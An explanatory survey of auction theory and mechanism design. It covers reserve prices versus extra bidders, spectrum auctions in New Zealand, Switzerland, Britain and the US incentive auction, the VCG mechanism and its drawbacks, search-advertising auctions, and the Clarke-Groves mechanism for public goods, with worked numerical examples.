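When two bidders' values are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, a reserve price of 50 adds 8.3 to the seller's average revenue in a second-price auction. Attracting a third bidder instead adds twice as much. The second-highest of three such values is 50 on average, so three bidders with no reserve raise more on average than the best possible auction with two.

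Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved this for any number of bidders. They assume that bidders are alike, that the regular case holds, and that the extra bidder is "serious", meaning that they value the item at least as much as the seller does. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof due to Kirkegaard. Suppose the seller runs the best auction for two bidders and, if the item doesn't sell, gives it to a third bidder for free. This procedure always sells the item and earns the same revenue as the two-bidder auction. Of all three-bidder auctions that always sell, the second-price auction earns the most, because it sells to the bidder with the highest virtual value. It therefore earns at least as much as the best two-bidder auction.

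If the third bidder has a probability p of wanting the item at all, average revenue is 33.3 + 16.7p, which is more than the reserve raises only if p is more than a half.

Bulow and Klemperer apply the result to company takeovers. In 1993 Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, although it knew that QVC was interested. It gave Viacom options on 24 million shares and promised it $100 million if another company bought Paramount. The boards argued that excluding rivals had secured a higher price than an auction would have. The Delaware courts sided with QVC, and the theorem supports them, since a seller does worse by negotiating perfectly with one buyer than by holding an ordinary auction with two similar ones.

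### Why the extra bidder may not come

The working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* criticises the theorem for taking the extra bidder as given. Suppose each bidder has to spend 10 on inspecting the item before learning what it is worth to them. With two bidders and no reserve, each gains 16.7 on average before that cost, so both come and the seller earns 33.3. With a reserve of 50, each of two bidders would gain only 8.3, but one bidder alone would gain 12.5, so only one comes and the seller earns 25. The reserve that was best for a fixed pair of bidders has reduced revenue by a quarter. Removing it would bring back the second bidder but wouldn't attract a third, because with three bidders each would gain only 8.3.

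A reserve price can instead attract more bidders when they decide one after another whether to enter. Bulow and Klemperer note that an early bidder may then bid high to scare off the rest, and a reserve makes that harder. In later work, they add that when entry is costly, dealing with buyers in turn is more efficient because later buyers can see the earlier bids before they spend anything. Sellers usually still prefer auctions, where buyers compete simultaneously.

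Bidders may also arrive without knowing exactly what the item is worth to them. In the model of *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (2023), buyers pay to learn their own values, but first they find out a little about their rivals to decide whether that is worthwhile. Those who expect to lose often don't learn their values precisely, so they compete less aggressively. An optimal reserve is then worth more to the seller than an extra buyer, the opposite of the 1996 result. Revenue in the model stays below the standard prediction even when information costs almost nothing.

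Entry also complicates the best-known laboratory result on revenue. In James Cox's 1982 experiments, first-price and descending auctions earned more than second-price ones because bidders shaded their bids too little. This suggests that sellers should use the first-price rule when the number of bidders is fixed and values are private. But bidders who pay more also gain less, and Ivanova-Stenzel and Salmon point out that real bidders can often choose which auction to enter, or stay away. Early theorists saw little reason to study that choice because revenue equivalence implied that bidders would be indifferent between formats.

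### Two spectrum sales with too few bidders

New Zealand was among the first countries to sell rights to radio spectrum. A 1989 law created the rights and allowed the government to sell them by market methods, without specifying which, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. In 1990 the government held sealed second-price auctions with no reserve. McAfee's *Auction Design for the Real World* reports two of the outcomes from McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994). One winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7,000,000 and paid NZ$5,000.

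The incentives worked as intended, since a company that valued the licence at NZ$7 million could safely bid that much. But the winner pays the second-highest bid, which can be almost anything when only one bidder is serious. The sealed format also revealed exactly how much the winner had been willing to pay. An ascending auction would have stopped at about the same price without revealing that.

A bidder who expected such weak rivals would have bid far less under a first-price rule, so the difference between bid and price doesn't measure lost revenue. The sale as a whole may not have been a failure. *New Zealand Spectrum Policy* (Crandall 1998) found that prices in New Zealand's cellular auctions were very similar to those in later American ascending auctions, after adjusting for demographic differences.

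A token reserve would have added little revenue in 1990. In July 2000 the government set a reserve of only NZ$10,000 on blocks of mobile spectrum that Vodafone won with bids of NZ$4.0 million and NZ$4.8 million, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *Auction 3, Management rights and spectrum licences*. The same reserve would have raised the 1990 prices of NZ$6 and NZ$5,000 to just NZ$10,000 each. To be useful, a reserve has to be close to what the leading bidder will pay, and the seller doesn't know that amount.

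Switzerland had less excuse, because other countries had already sold similar licences. In late 2000 it offered four third-generation mobile licences by ascending auction. Nine companies planned to bid, but the number fell to four in the week before the auction. The government allowed last-minute agreements to bid jointly, and at least one company gave up after its consultants explained how little chance it had under ascending rules. The four remaining bidders had almost nothing to compete for, and the licences sold for 2.5 per cent above the reserve price.

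Switzerland's 2000 auction of 3G mobile licences raised 20 euros per person, compared with 650 in Britain earlier that year. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, accepts that enthusiasm for the technology had cooled over the year, but analysts were still forecasting 400 to 600 euros per person for Switzerland in the week before the sale. The government postponed the auction for a month and tried to change the rules, but the four remaining bidders successfully argued that it was legally bound to keep the original rules.

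Klemperer blames the low reserve and the ascending format. In an ascending auction, a stronger company can always top a weaker one's bid, so the weaker one has little reason to enter. In a sealed first-price auction, the stronger company bids less than the item is worth to it, so the weaker one sometimes wins. That possibility attracts bidders but makes the sale less efficient.

Britain originally planned a hybrid, in which an ascending auction would run until five bidders remained for four licences and a round of sealed bids would follow. It dropped the sealed round when a fifth licence became available, because there were only four existing operators and one licence was certain to go to a newcomer. Nine newcomers entered, and the sale raised 39 billion euros. Klemperer was the British government's main adviser on auction theory, so his account is not neutral. The claim that a hybrid would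 have rescued the Swiss sale rests on economic reasoning and laboratory tests, since no country in the comparison used one.

### Sellers who don't know how values are spread

Myerson's reserve depends on F, the distribution of values, which a seller can easily get wrong. If a seller believes that values run from 0 to 200 when the true range is 0 to 100, they will set a reserve of 100 and never sell anything, even though bidders are still honest. Myerson warned that "garbage-in, garbage-out" applies to auctions as to any other calculation.

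The alternative is to look for rules that do fairly well whatever the distribution. Hartline derives one such guarantee from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem. Dropping one of n similar bidders reduces the best auction's revenue by at most 1/n, and a second-price auction with all n bidders earns at least as much as the best auction with n − 1. So in the regular case, a second-price auction without a reserve earns at least 1 − 1/n of the best possible revenue, which is half with two bidders and two-thirds with three. In the evenly spread example, it earns 80 per cent with two bidders and 94 per cent with three.

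For two bidders in the regular case, the best known guarantee is 52.5 per cent, from a 2026 auction that sometimes sells to the lower bidder. No auction can guarantee more than 55.6 per cent. Under a stricter assumption, which uniform, normal and exponential distributions satisfy, the second-price auction is the best choice and guarantees 71.5 per cent.

These figures give the share of the best possible revenue that an auction earns. Economists have more often tried to maximise the lowest revenue, or to minimise the largest shortfall (the *regret*). Hartline compares the three aims for a seller with a single buyer whose value lies between 1 and some upper limit. The table applies the formulas to a limit of 100.

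| Seller's aim | Best pricing rule | Lowest revenue | Lowest share of the best revenue | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum revenue | Always charge 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| Highest minimum share | Random price from 1 to 100 | 0.18 | 18% | 82.2 |
| Smallest maximum shortfall | Random price from 36.8 to 100 | 0 | 0% | 36.8 |

Each rule does badly by the other two standards. A seller who cares only about the minimum revenue sets a price of 1 and gives up almost all the possible revenue if the buyer's value is high. Hartline prefers the share because it still gives a useful guarantee when nobody knows whether the item is worth cents or millions. Critics object that a share depends on where one puts zero, even though adding a constant to everyone's payoffs changes nobody's behaviour. Hartline replies that zero has a natural meaning here, namely no sale.

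### The revelation gap

The revelation principle doesn't hold for a seller who doesn't know the distribution of bidders' values. Its proof has the seller work out the message each bidder would have sent, but that message usually depends on the distribution, which the bidders may know and the seller doesn't. The *revelation gap* is the fraction of the best possible guarantee that the seller loses by using only direct mechanisms.

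Suppose a seller has one buyer and knows the value, s, of one past buyer, drawn from the same distribution. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, charging s earns 16.7 on average, while the best price, 50, earns 25. In another scheme that Hartline describes, the buyer has to accept or refuse a price of 0.824 × s before seeing s. A buyer who knows the distribution expects to pay 41.2, since s averages 50, and accepts if their value is at least that. The seller then earns 24.2 on average.

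Under the stricter assumption about distributions, this scheme guarantees at least 77.2 per cent of the best revenue, while no direct mechanism can guarantee more than 64.8 per cent. The revelation gap is between 16 and 31 per cent. The gap is much larger for trade between one buyer and one seller without a subsidy, where no direct mechanism guarantees any share of the achievable gains, but letting a randomly chosen side name a price guarantees half.

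If bidders know the distribution of their values, a designer could ask them for it, check their answers against one another and run Myerson's auction. Hartline regards this as a defect of the model, since in theory it would solve the whole problem.

### Is it sensible to plan for the worst?

A seller can also benefit from knowing exactly what bidders know about one another. In an example from Myerson's paper, two bidders each value the item at 10 or 100, and whichever value a bidder has, there is a two-in-three chance that the other has the same one. The seller sells the item to a bidder who reports the highest value, at that price. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a bet that costs them 30 if the other bidder reports 100 and pays them 15 if the other reports 10.

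An honest bidder with a value of 10 breaks even on the bet on average. A bidder with a value of 100 who claims 10 loses 15 on average, which exactly cancels the gain from the chance to buy cheaply. The seller collects the item's entire value, 70 on average. But the bet must be based on the right probabilities. If the chance of a match were actually one in two, an honest low bidder would lose 7.5 on average and stay away.

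Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, describe how Myerson came across such cases in the late 1970s, when he had a $100 budget for computer time and each run cost 25 cents. In the first two runs, the bidders' values were correlated, and the seller earned as much as if the bidders had no private information. Myerson built the theory on the third run, in which the values were independent and private information cost the seller money.

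Brooks and Du think this was not a coincidence. They propose that designers look for the bidder information that would be hardest to design for, then find the best rules for that case. The hardest cases tend to be simple, because when bidders have complicated knowledge about their rivals, the seller can offer bets based on it. Rules that do well in the hardest case also keep working when circumstances change, as a second-price auction does, unlike Myerson's bets.

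Tilman Börgers has objected that a designer could add options to the rules so that the mechanism also adapts to easier conditions. Brooks and Du answer that nobody could play the expanded mechanism as intended, because it would need a different set of bets for every pattern of beliefs. Their answer is persuasive about bidders, but it relies on a notion of simplicity that they admit they can't define.

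A seller with good records also has less to gain from planning for the worst. With two bidders in the regular case, an auction without a reserve is guaranteed to earn at least 50 per cent of the highest possible average revenue. But a seller who knows that values are evenly spread loses only 20 per cent by leaving out the reserve, and can avoid that loss by setting one. Myerson thought the seller should estimate the probabilities as well as possible and choose the auction with the highest average revenue, as in any other decision under uncertainty.

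### Learning from past bids

Sellers who hold many auctions can estimate the distribution of bidders' values from earlier bids, though some formats record more than others. A sealed second-price auction without a reserve is the most informative in principle, because honest bids equal the bidders' values. An ascending auction doesn't record the most the winner would have paid, and a descending auction records only one price. First-price bids have to be converted into values. With two bidders and evenly spread values, the seller would double each bid, but this is correct only if bidders shade their bids as the theory predicts, and laboratory bidders don't. All these records become less reliable if the same bidders return and realise that bidding high may raise the reserve in later auctions.

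When an item has a common value, meaning it is worth the same unknown amount to every bidder, its price provides information about that value. *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026) examines sales of several identical items, both when winners pay their own bids and when they all pay the highest losing bid. In the standard equilibria of both formats, bidders with higher estimates bid more, so a price reveals the estimate at a particular rank among the bidders. This makes it possible to compare how informative different ranks are, though a more informative price is not necessarily higher.

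A reserve also limits what a seller can learn from past auctions, because bidders whose values are below it don't bid. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (2026) analyses this problem for second-price auctions. A seller who has always used a reserve of 50 can work out from old bids whether 60 would earn more, but not whether 40 would. To find that out, they have to hold some auctions with a lower reserve and accept the lost revenue if 50 was better.

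## Selling several items at once

When a seller has several items, the value of each to a bidder may depend on which others the bidder gets. A mobile phone company may have little use for a licence in one city without the licence for a neighbouring city. Another company may want either licence but not both. To choose the best allocation, the seller needs to know what each combination of items, or *package*, is worth to each bidder.

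Vickrey extended the second-price rule to several identical items in the 1961 paper. Economists later combined his work with Clarke and Groves's work on public goods to form the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (*VCG*) *mechanism*, which works for any mix of items. It is one of the most admired designs in the field, but sellers hardly ever use it.

### The VCG mechanism

The auctioneer follows three steps:

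1. Ask each bidder to report a value for every package.
2. Choose the allocation with the largest total reported value.
3. Charge each winner the loss that their presence causes the others. This is the most the others could have had in total without the winner, minus what they get with the winner there.

With a single item, this is the second-price rule. The winner pays the runner-up's bid because the runner-up would otherwise have won the item. If the items are identical and each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last, someone who wins two pays the sum of the two highest losing bids from other people. If those bids were 12 and 11, the winner pays 23.

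The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy is short. Take one bidder, Ana, and hold fixed whatever the others report, true or false. For any allocation x, let v(x) be what x is really worth to Ana and W(x) its total reported value to the others. Let α be the largest total the others could have had without her. If the auctioneer chooses x, Ana pays α − W(x), so she gains

v(x) − [α − W(x)] = v(x) + W(x) − α.

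Ana can't change α, because it depends only on the others' reports. Her report affects only the choice of x, and she wants the x that maximises v(x) + W(x). The auctioneer chooses the x that maximises her *reported* value plus W(x). If she tells the truth, these two sums are the same, so no lie can get her a better result. She can't lose money by telling the truth either, because the auctioneer could have given her nothing, which would leave her with a gain of zero, and chose something at least as good.

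The VCG mechanism is therefore both strategy-proof and efficient, and under weak assumptions it is the only such mechanism that charges losing bidders nothing. Ausubel and Milgrom prove this in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* and trace the result to Jerry Green, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Bengt Holmström. A seller who dislikes the VCG prices must give up some efficiency, some of the incentive to bid honestly, or the promise that losers pay nothing.

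### How an extra bidder can reduce revenue

Suppose Ana offers 10 for items A and B together and has no use for either alone. Ben values A at 9 and Chloe values B at 9. The best allocation gives A to Ben and B to Chloe, for a total value of 18. Without Ben, Ana would take both items, and the others would get a total value of 10. With Ben, they get 9, Chloe's value, so Ben pays the difference of 1. Chloe pays 1 for the same reason. The seller earns 2, although Ana offered 10 for both items.

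If Chloe had not bid, Ana would have won both items and paid 9, the value that Ben lost. Chloe's bid cuts the seller's revenue from 9 to 2. In a more extreme example from Ausubel and Milgrom, three bidders are each willing to pay $2 billion, one for a pair of spectrum licences and the other two for a single licence each, and the seller earns nothing.

The problem arises because Ana wants both items or nothing. If she valued each item at 5, and so the pair at 10, an extra bidder would help the seller as usual.

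| Bidders present | Revenue if Ana wants only the pair, at 10 | Revenue if Ana values each item at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 9 | 5 |
| Ana, Ben and Chloe | 2 | 10 |

Items are *substitutes* for a bidder if raising the price of one never makes the bidder want less of another. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that when this holds for every bidder, low revenue of this kind can't occur. If it fails for even one bidder, the others can have values that lead to such low revenue.

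One test of the prices is whether the outcome is in the *core*, the set of outcomes from which no group can break away and do better by trading among themselves. The VCG outcome is outside the core because Ana could offer the seller 6 for both items, leaving both of them better off. For the outcome to be in the core, Ben and Chloe would have to pay at least 10 between them. The least Ben could pay in the core is 1, with Chloe paying 9, and the least Chloe could pay is 1, with Ben paying 9. VCG charges each of them 1, for a total of only 2.

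The same prices distort companies' decisions before the auction. Ben and Chloe together gain 16. If they merged, the combined company would have to beat Ana's bid of 10 on its own and would gain only 8, so merging is worthwhile only if it makes the two items worth at least 8 more. The low prices also make it possible to profit from bidding jointly or under false names. Bidders may think the prices are unfair. For example, suppose two bidders compete for two identical items. One bids 12 for a single item and 13 for both, and the other bids 12 and 20. Each wins one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1.

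### Why sellers rarely use it

With n items there are 2ⁿ − 1 packages, so ten items make 1,023 packages and twenty make more than a million. Bidders have to work out what each package is worth to them, which takes time and money, and then tell the auctioneer. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, points out that the process's promised efficiency does not account for that time and money.

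The auctioneer then has to find the best allocation, and must solve the problem again with each winner left out in turn to set the prices. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. Many cases are easy, including sales of only a few items. The proof that honesty is the best strategy relies on the auctioneer finding the true maximum, so it fails if the auctioneer in a large sale settles for a nearly best allocation. A bidder may then be able to steer the auctioneer to a better allocation by lying. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) describes VCG as infeasible for problems of this kind because it requires computing optimal outcomes.

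Limited budgets also invalidate the proof, which assumes quasi-linear utility and therefore that bidders can pay up to their full value. Suppose company A values each of two licences at $1 billion but can bid no more than $1.2 billion in total. Company B bids $800 million for one licence. Company C will bid either $1.1 billion for one or nothing, depending on a deal elsewhere. If C bids nothing, A can win both licences only by bidding less than $400 million for a single one, because otherwise A's and B's bids for one licence each would total at least $1.2 billion. If C bids $1.1 billion, A must bid more than $800 million for a single licence to win anything. A has no bid that is best in both cases, although it could afford the $800 million that it would pay in either. Rothkopf once advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million.

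Honest bids also reveal private information that others can use against the bidder. Rothkopf imagines a construction company that bids its true cost of $100 million for a public contract and wins at the next-lowest bid, $150 million. The banks, unions and licensing boards it deals with afterwards all know that it has $50 million to spare, so the company would have done better to bid more than its cost. Encryption could hide the bids. Ausubel and Milgrom think this objection is less serious than the others, since people routinely tell eBay and other auction sites the most they would pay.

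Some of Rothkopf's reasons apply even to one item. If a bidder's value is anywhere from 0 to 10 and everyone knows that the only rival's value is between 5 and 10, the bidder loses nothing by staying away whenever their value is below 5. If bidding costs even a cent, staying away is better. The seller's average revenue then drops from 4.58 to 3.33, because the losing bid would have set the price. Someone who can buy the same thing next week has no dominant strategy today either, because the value of winning now depends on the likely price in the next auction.

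Rothkopf declined to rank his thirteen reasons why VCG is impractical, since which ones matter depends on the sale. Ausubel and Milgrom think complexity can't fully explain why VCG is rarely used. Chile has bought school milk and London has bought bus services in auctions with package bids, so small package auctions are feasible, yet the organisers didn't use VCG prices. Ausubel and Milgrom consider the risk of very low revenue enough to rule out VCG for most practical purposes. That seems right for governments selling spectrum, because the public judges those sales largely by the money they raise.

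### Ascending auctions for many licences

In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began to auction spectrum licences using the *simultaneous ascending auction*. Bidders can raise the price of any licence in each round, and bidding stays open on all of them until a round passes with no new bids. An activity rule stops bidders from waiting to see what others do, because those who bid on too little lose the right to bid on more later. Bidders can watch prices form and switch to a cheaper licence if the one they wanted becomes expensive. The format was among the inventions that won Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson the 2020 Nobel prize in economics. *Discovering Auctions* (Teytelboym, Li and colleagues, 2021) surveys their work.

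It works well when licences are substitutes. When they are not, bidders face the *exposure problem*, the risk of winning only part of a package. Suppose Ana again values A and B at 10 together and at nothing apart, while Ben values A at 3 and Chloe values B at 9. Ben stops at 3, leaving Ana with the high bid on A. Once the price of B passes 7, the pair costs more than it is worth to Ana, but if she stops, she must pay 3 for an item she can't use. She loses less by continuing. Chloe stops at 9, and Ana pays 12 for a pair worth 10 to her. The items should have gone to Ben and Chloe, who value them at 12 in total. A more cautious Ana might not bid at all, but she would then miss packages that she ought to win.

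Even without such packages, bidders may gain by asking for fewer items than they want, which is called *demand reduction*. Suppose Ana values each of two identical licences at 10, and Ben wants just one, which he values at 6. If she tries to win both, Ben keeps bidding until the price of each licence reaches 6, and she gains 20 − 12 = 8. If she settles for one at the start, Ben takes the other, the price stays near zero and she gains almost 10. The seller then earns almost nothing instead of 12, and Ben gets a licence that Ana values more than he does. Under VCG, Ana would have no reason to hold back, because she would win both licences for a total of 6 and gain 14.

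### Package bidding

Letting people bid on packages removes the exposure problem, since Ana can offer 10 for the pair and never win just one item. Ausubel and Milgrom (2001), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, analyse a format in which bidders name their own packages and raise their offers round by round. If everyone bids straightforwardly, the outcome is the one in the core that earns the seller least. In the example with values of 10, 9 and 9, Ben and Chloe therefore pay 10 in total, five times what they would pay under VCG.

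However, Ben and Chloe may not bid straightforwardly, because each would like the other to pay most of the 10. If both hold back, hoping the other will raise their offer, Ana wins the pair even though it is worth nearly twice as much to Ben and Chloe together as it is to her. Package bidding therefore helps large bidders at the expense of small ones, while the simultaneous ascending auction does the reverse.

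Regulators in several countries moved to the *combinatorial clock auction*, which has two stages. Prices first rise on a clock while bidders say how many licences they want. Then everyone submits sealed bids for packages, and the auctioneer picks the combination with the highest total bid and charges prices based on the VCG rule. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, show that this auction has many equilibria, including some in which bidders ask for too little, or for too much to hurt a rival.

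Under VCG prices, a bidder can hurt a rival by bidding falsely. Suppose Ana and Ben again compete for two identical licences. Ana values them at 10 each, while Ben values one at 6 and has no use for a second. If both bid honestly, Ana wins both licences and pays 6. If Ben also bids 14 for the pair, Ana still wins both but pays 14. Ben wins nothing and pays nothing either way, so the false bid is attractive if he wants Ana to have less money to spend on her network.

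### The incentive auction

In its most ambitious auction, the FCC had to buy frequencies as well as sell them. Americans were watching less television over the air and using far more mobile data, so the government wanted to move some frequencies from television stations to phone companies. Phone companies need the same frequencies over large areas, so almost any station using them could have held up the deal by demanding an exorbitant price.

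Congress weakened this position in a 2012 law that guaranteed each station interference-free coverage of its area on some channel, but not necessarily its present one. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, who advised the FCC on the design, explain the effect in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (2017) with three stations along a line. The northern and southern stations share channel 4, and the central one, which would interfere with both on the same channel, uses channel 3. The government wants to clear channel 4.

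Suppose the northern and southern stations are worth 3 each to their owners and the central one 8, and two phone companies each value the cleared channel at 10. If the northern and southern stations owned channel 4 outright, VCG would pay each of them 7, which is the 10 that their sale makes possible minus the 3 that the other station gives up. The government would pay out 14 and collect 10. Under the new law, it could instead buy out the central station and move the other two to channel 3. That option cuts each VCG payment to 5, the central station's 8 minus the other station's 3, and eliminates the deficit.

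The law did not remove the computational problem. The FCC had to fit nearly 3,000 American and Canadian stations into fewer channels while respecting about 2.7 million rules of the form "if this station uses this channel, that one can't use that channel". Even checking whether a given set of stations fits is NP-hard. Finding the most valuable set that fits is harder still, and the designers couldn't do it for the whole country even with weeks on powerful computers. Approximation would not have helped. Milgrom and Segal (2019) calculate in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* that with 2,000 stations, a 1 per cent error in one of the two totals behind a VCG price would shift that price by 20 times the value of an average station.

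The FCC used a *descending clock auction* instead. It offered each station a high price for its broadcasting rights, then lowered the offers round by round. A station that refused a lower offer left the auction for good and kept a place on the air. Before each cut, software checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels alongside those that had already left. If it couldn't, its offer froze, and the government would buy its rights at that price if the auction ended there.

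The FCC scaled each station's offer by a number it called the volume, which was the square root of the product of the station's audience and the number of stations it might interfere with. A station that was hard to fit in therefore received a higher offer and tended to stay in the auction longer.

In the three-station example, suppose the central station has twice the volume of the others. When the basic price reaches 4, the central station is offered 8, and it leaves the auction at the next cut. It takes the one remaining channel, so the other two stations can't fit, and their prices freeze at 4 each. The government pays 8 in total, compared with 10 under VCG.

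The result isn't always so good. If the northern station were worth 4, the southern one 1 and the central one 7, the northern station would leave the auction first, and the government would buy the central station for 8. It would take a station worth 7 off the air when it could have taken off the other two, worth 5 in total.

An owner with one station who could only sell it or stay on the air didn't need to understand any of this. The offers never rose and the owner could leave at any cut, so the best plan was to stay in the auction until the offer fell below the station's value. Economists call this property obvious strategy-proofness, because the best plan is easier to recognize than it is in VCG. If the software ran out of time on a check, the auctioneer treated the station as one that couldn't fit and froze its price, which might cost the government money but gave nobody a reason to lie.

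Failures still made the auction more expensive, so the designers built their own solver. They generated more than a million test problems from simulated auctions, then used a computer search to find eight algorithms that worked well side by side. Together, the eight solved over 96 per cent of the problems within a minute, compared with about 80 per cent for the best existing solver of the same type. The real auction needed about 75,000 checks.

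The FCC also used the auction to decide how much spectrum to clear. The auction opened in March 2016 with a target of 126 megahertz, or 21 television channels. Clearing that much would have cost $86.4 billion, but the phone companies offered only $23.5 billion in the ascending auction that followed. The FCC lowered the target three times, resuming both auctions each time, until the phone companies' bids covered the cost.

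That happened in January 2017, at a target of 84 megahertz, and the FCC formally closed the auction in April. Phone companies and other buyers paid $19.8 billion before discounts. T-Mobile spent the most, nearly $8 billion. In the speech *Remarks of Gary M Epstein*, Epstein (2017), the head of the FCC's auction team, said the FCC paid just over $10 billion to 175 stations, set aside $1.75 billion to help others move, and had more than $7 billion left for reducing the federal deficit. Of those 175 stations, 30 moved to less desirable frequencies for a smaller payment and 145 gave up their channels, though 133 of the 145 planned to share another station's channel. Another 957 stations that hadn't sold had to change channels.

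Nobody can calculate the ideal outcome for the whole country, but the designers could calculate it for a smaller region around New York. In five simulations of the clock auction, the value of the stations that went off the air was on average 5 per cent above the minimum, and the government paid 24 per cent less than under VCG. The VCG calculations each took more than 90 days of processor time, while the clock auction took less than an hour and a half.

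The same group was more critical of the auction after later simulations, reported in Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*. The simulations used two models of what stations were worth, one based on bids that the FCC released two years after the sale. Replacing the custom solver with the best existing one would have raised costs by more than 20 per cent. But starting with too high a target and working down raised average costs by 4 to 50 per cent compared with an auction that started at the final target. Paying less to stations with small audiences, which had been politically contentious, saved money under one model and cost slightly more under the other.

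The simulations also assume that owners bid honestly, but some had reason not to. Someone with several stations could hold one back to raise the price of the others. Because owners could also choose to move to other frequencies, honesty was no longer clearly the best strategy even for someone with a single station.

### Search advertising

Search engines sell several items with each query, because each results page has several places for advertisements. An advertiser pays only when a user clicks, and a higher place gets more clicks. Each advertiser can therefore bid one price per click instead of bidding separately for each place.

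Overture, which Yahoo later bought, started selling places this way in 1997 and charged each advertiser its own bid, but prices never settled. Suppose the top place gets 200 clicks an hour and the next one 100, and three advertisers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Ben bids $2.01 to beat Chloe, so Ana bids $2.02 to beat Ben, Ben answers with $2.03, and so on. Advertisers bought software to change their bids faster than their rivals.

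In 2002 Google introduced a different rule, the *generalised second-price auction*, in which each advertiser pays the bid of the one directly below. By 2005 Google earned $6.14 billion a year, over 98 per cent of it from these auctions. The rule is the same as Vickrey's when there is only one place to sell. With several places, a lower bid can win a lower place at a lower price, an option that the winner of a Vickrey auction doesn't have.

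Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, show this by changing the second place to 199 clicks, compared with 200 for the first. If all three advertisers bid honestly, Ana gets first place and pays Ben's bid of $4 per click. If she bids $3 instead, she drops to second and pays Chloe's bid of $2 per click.

| Payment rule | Ana's gain if she bids $10 (her value) | Ana's gain if she bids $3 |
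|---|---|---|
| Generalised second-price | 200 × ($10 − $4) = $1,200 | 199 × ($10 − $2) = $1,592 |
| VCG | $2,000 − $402 = $1,598 | $1,990 − $398 = $1,592 |

Bidding low gains Ana $392 under Google's rule but loses her $6 under VCG. Her VCG payment of $402 equals the loss she causes the others. When she takes the top place, Ben loses one click, worth $4, and Chloe loses all 199 clicks in the second place, worth $398.

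Google's advertising nevertheless invoked Vickrey and said that its auction used "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" so that customers wouldn't feel they had paid too much. Li describes this as an incorrect claim that bidding one's value was a dominant strategy, though *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) says only that Google's materials appeared to imply it. An advertiser who bid their true value as a result could have lost a lot of money. In the example, Ana's honest bid costs her a quarter of her possible gain.

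Google's error did less harm to the market as a whole, because advertisers can change their bids at any time and learn from the results. Edelman and colleagues look for bids at which nobody would want to swap places and payments with the advertiser above them. When the two places get 200 and 199 clicks, one such set of bids is $10 from Ana, $2.01 from Ben and $2 from Chloe. Ana then pays $402 and Ben $398, as under VCG, but only because Ben bids about half of what a click is worth to him. Every other set of bids that meets the condition earns the search engine at least as much, and the places still go to the advertisers who value them most.

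Edelman and colleagues suggest that Google and Yahoo didn't switch to VCG partly because it is hard to explain to advertisers and would earn less than the existing rule until they stopped bidding below their values. Facebook chose VCG for its advertisements, making it one of the few large sellers to use the mechanism.

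## Paying for shared projects and arranging trade between two parties

An auctioneer can refuse a licence to a company that doesn't pay, but a town can't keep people who don't pay from enjoying clean air or a bridge open to everyone, so each person has a reason to let the others pay. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that no rules could bring about an efficient amount of such public goods. In a passage that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes, he wrote that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much they want them.

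Suppose a bridge costs 90, and Ana values it at 55, Ben at 40 and Chloe at 10. Building it is efficient because its total value, 105, exceeds its cost. If the town charges people in proportion to the values they report, all three will understate their values. If it charges each person 30 and builds whenever the reported values add up to at least 90, Ana and Ben will exaggerate, because they gain 25 and 10 from the bridge. Chloe will say that it is worth nothing to her, because she loses 20.

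### The Clarke-Groves mechanism

The Clarke-Groves mechanism keeps the equal shares of 30 and adds a tax on anyone whose report changes the decision. The town checks Ana's report by looking at Ben and Chloe alone. After paying their shares, Ben gains 10 and Chloe loses 20, so together they would be 10 better off without the bridge. The bridge would not be built without Ana's report, so economists call her *pivotal*. She pays a tax of 10, equal to the others' combined loss. Ben and Chloe pay no tax, because the bridge would go ahead without either one's report.

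This is the VCG mechanism applied to a yes-or-no decision, so the same proof shows that honesty is a dominant strategy. The bridge goes ahead whenever Ana reports 40 or more, and she then pays 40 in all. Her report can't change that price, and if she reported less than 40, she would only lose a bridge that she values at 55. Chloe could stop the project by claiming that it would harm her by more than 5, but she would then owe a tax of 35, the combined loss to Ana and Ben, whereas she loses only 20 if she reports honestly.

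Chloe still ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had proposed the bridge. The Academy's survey describes another version that avoids this. If the bridge goes ahead, each person pays the cost of the bridge minus the total value that the others report.

| | Value | Payment: equal share plus tax | Gain | Payment: cost minus others' values | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 55 | 40 | 15 | 40 | 15 |
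| Ben | 40 | 30 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Chloe | 10 | 30 | −20 | −5 | 15 |
| Total | 105 | 100 | 5 | 60 | 45 |

In the second version each person gains 15, the whole net benefit of the bridge, so nobody wants to distort the decision. But the town collects only 60 and has to find the other 30 elsewhere.

The version with the tax has the opposite problem, since the town collects 100 for a bridge that costs 90. The town can't share out the extra 10 equally without giving people a reason to misreport their values. Each person would get back 3.33, but Chloe could do better by reporting a value of 0. Ana's tax would then rise to 20, Ben would become pivotal and owe 5, and Chloe's refund would rise to 8.33. Ben could also gain by reporting 30, because that alone would raise Ana's tax to 20. If both misreported in these ways, the reported values would add up to only 85 and the town wouldn't build the bridge.

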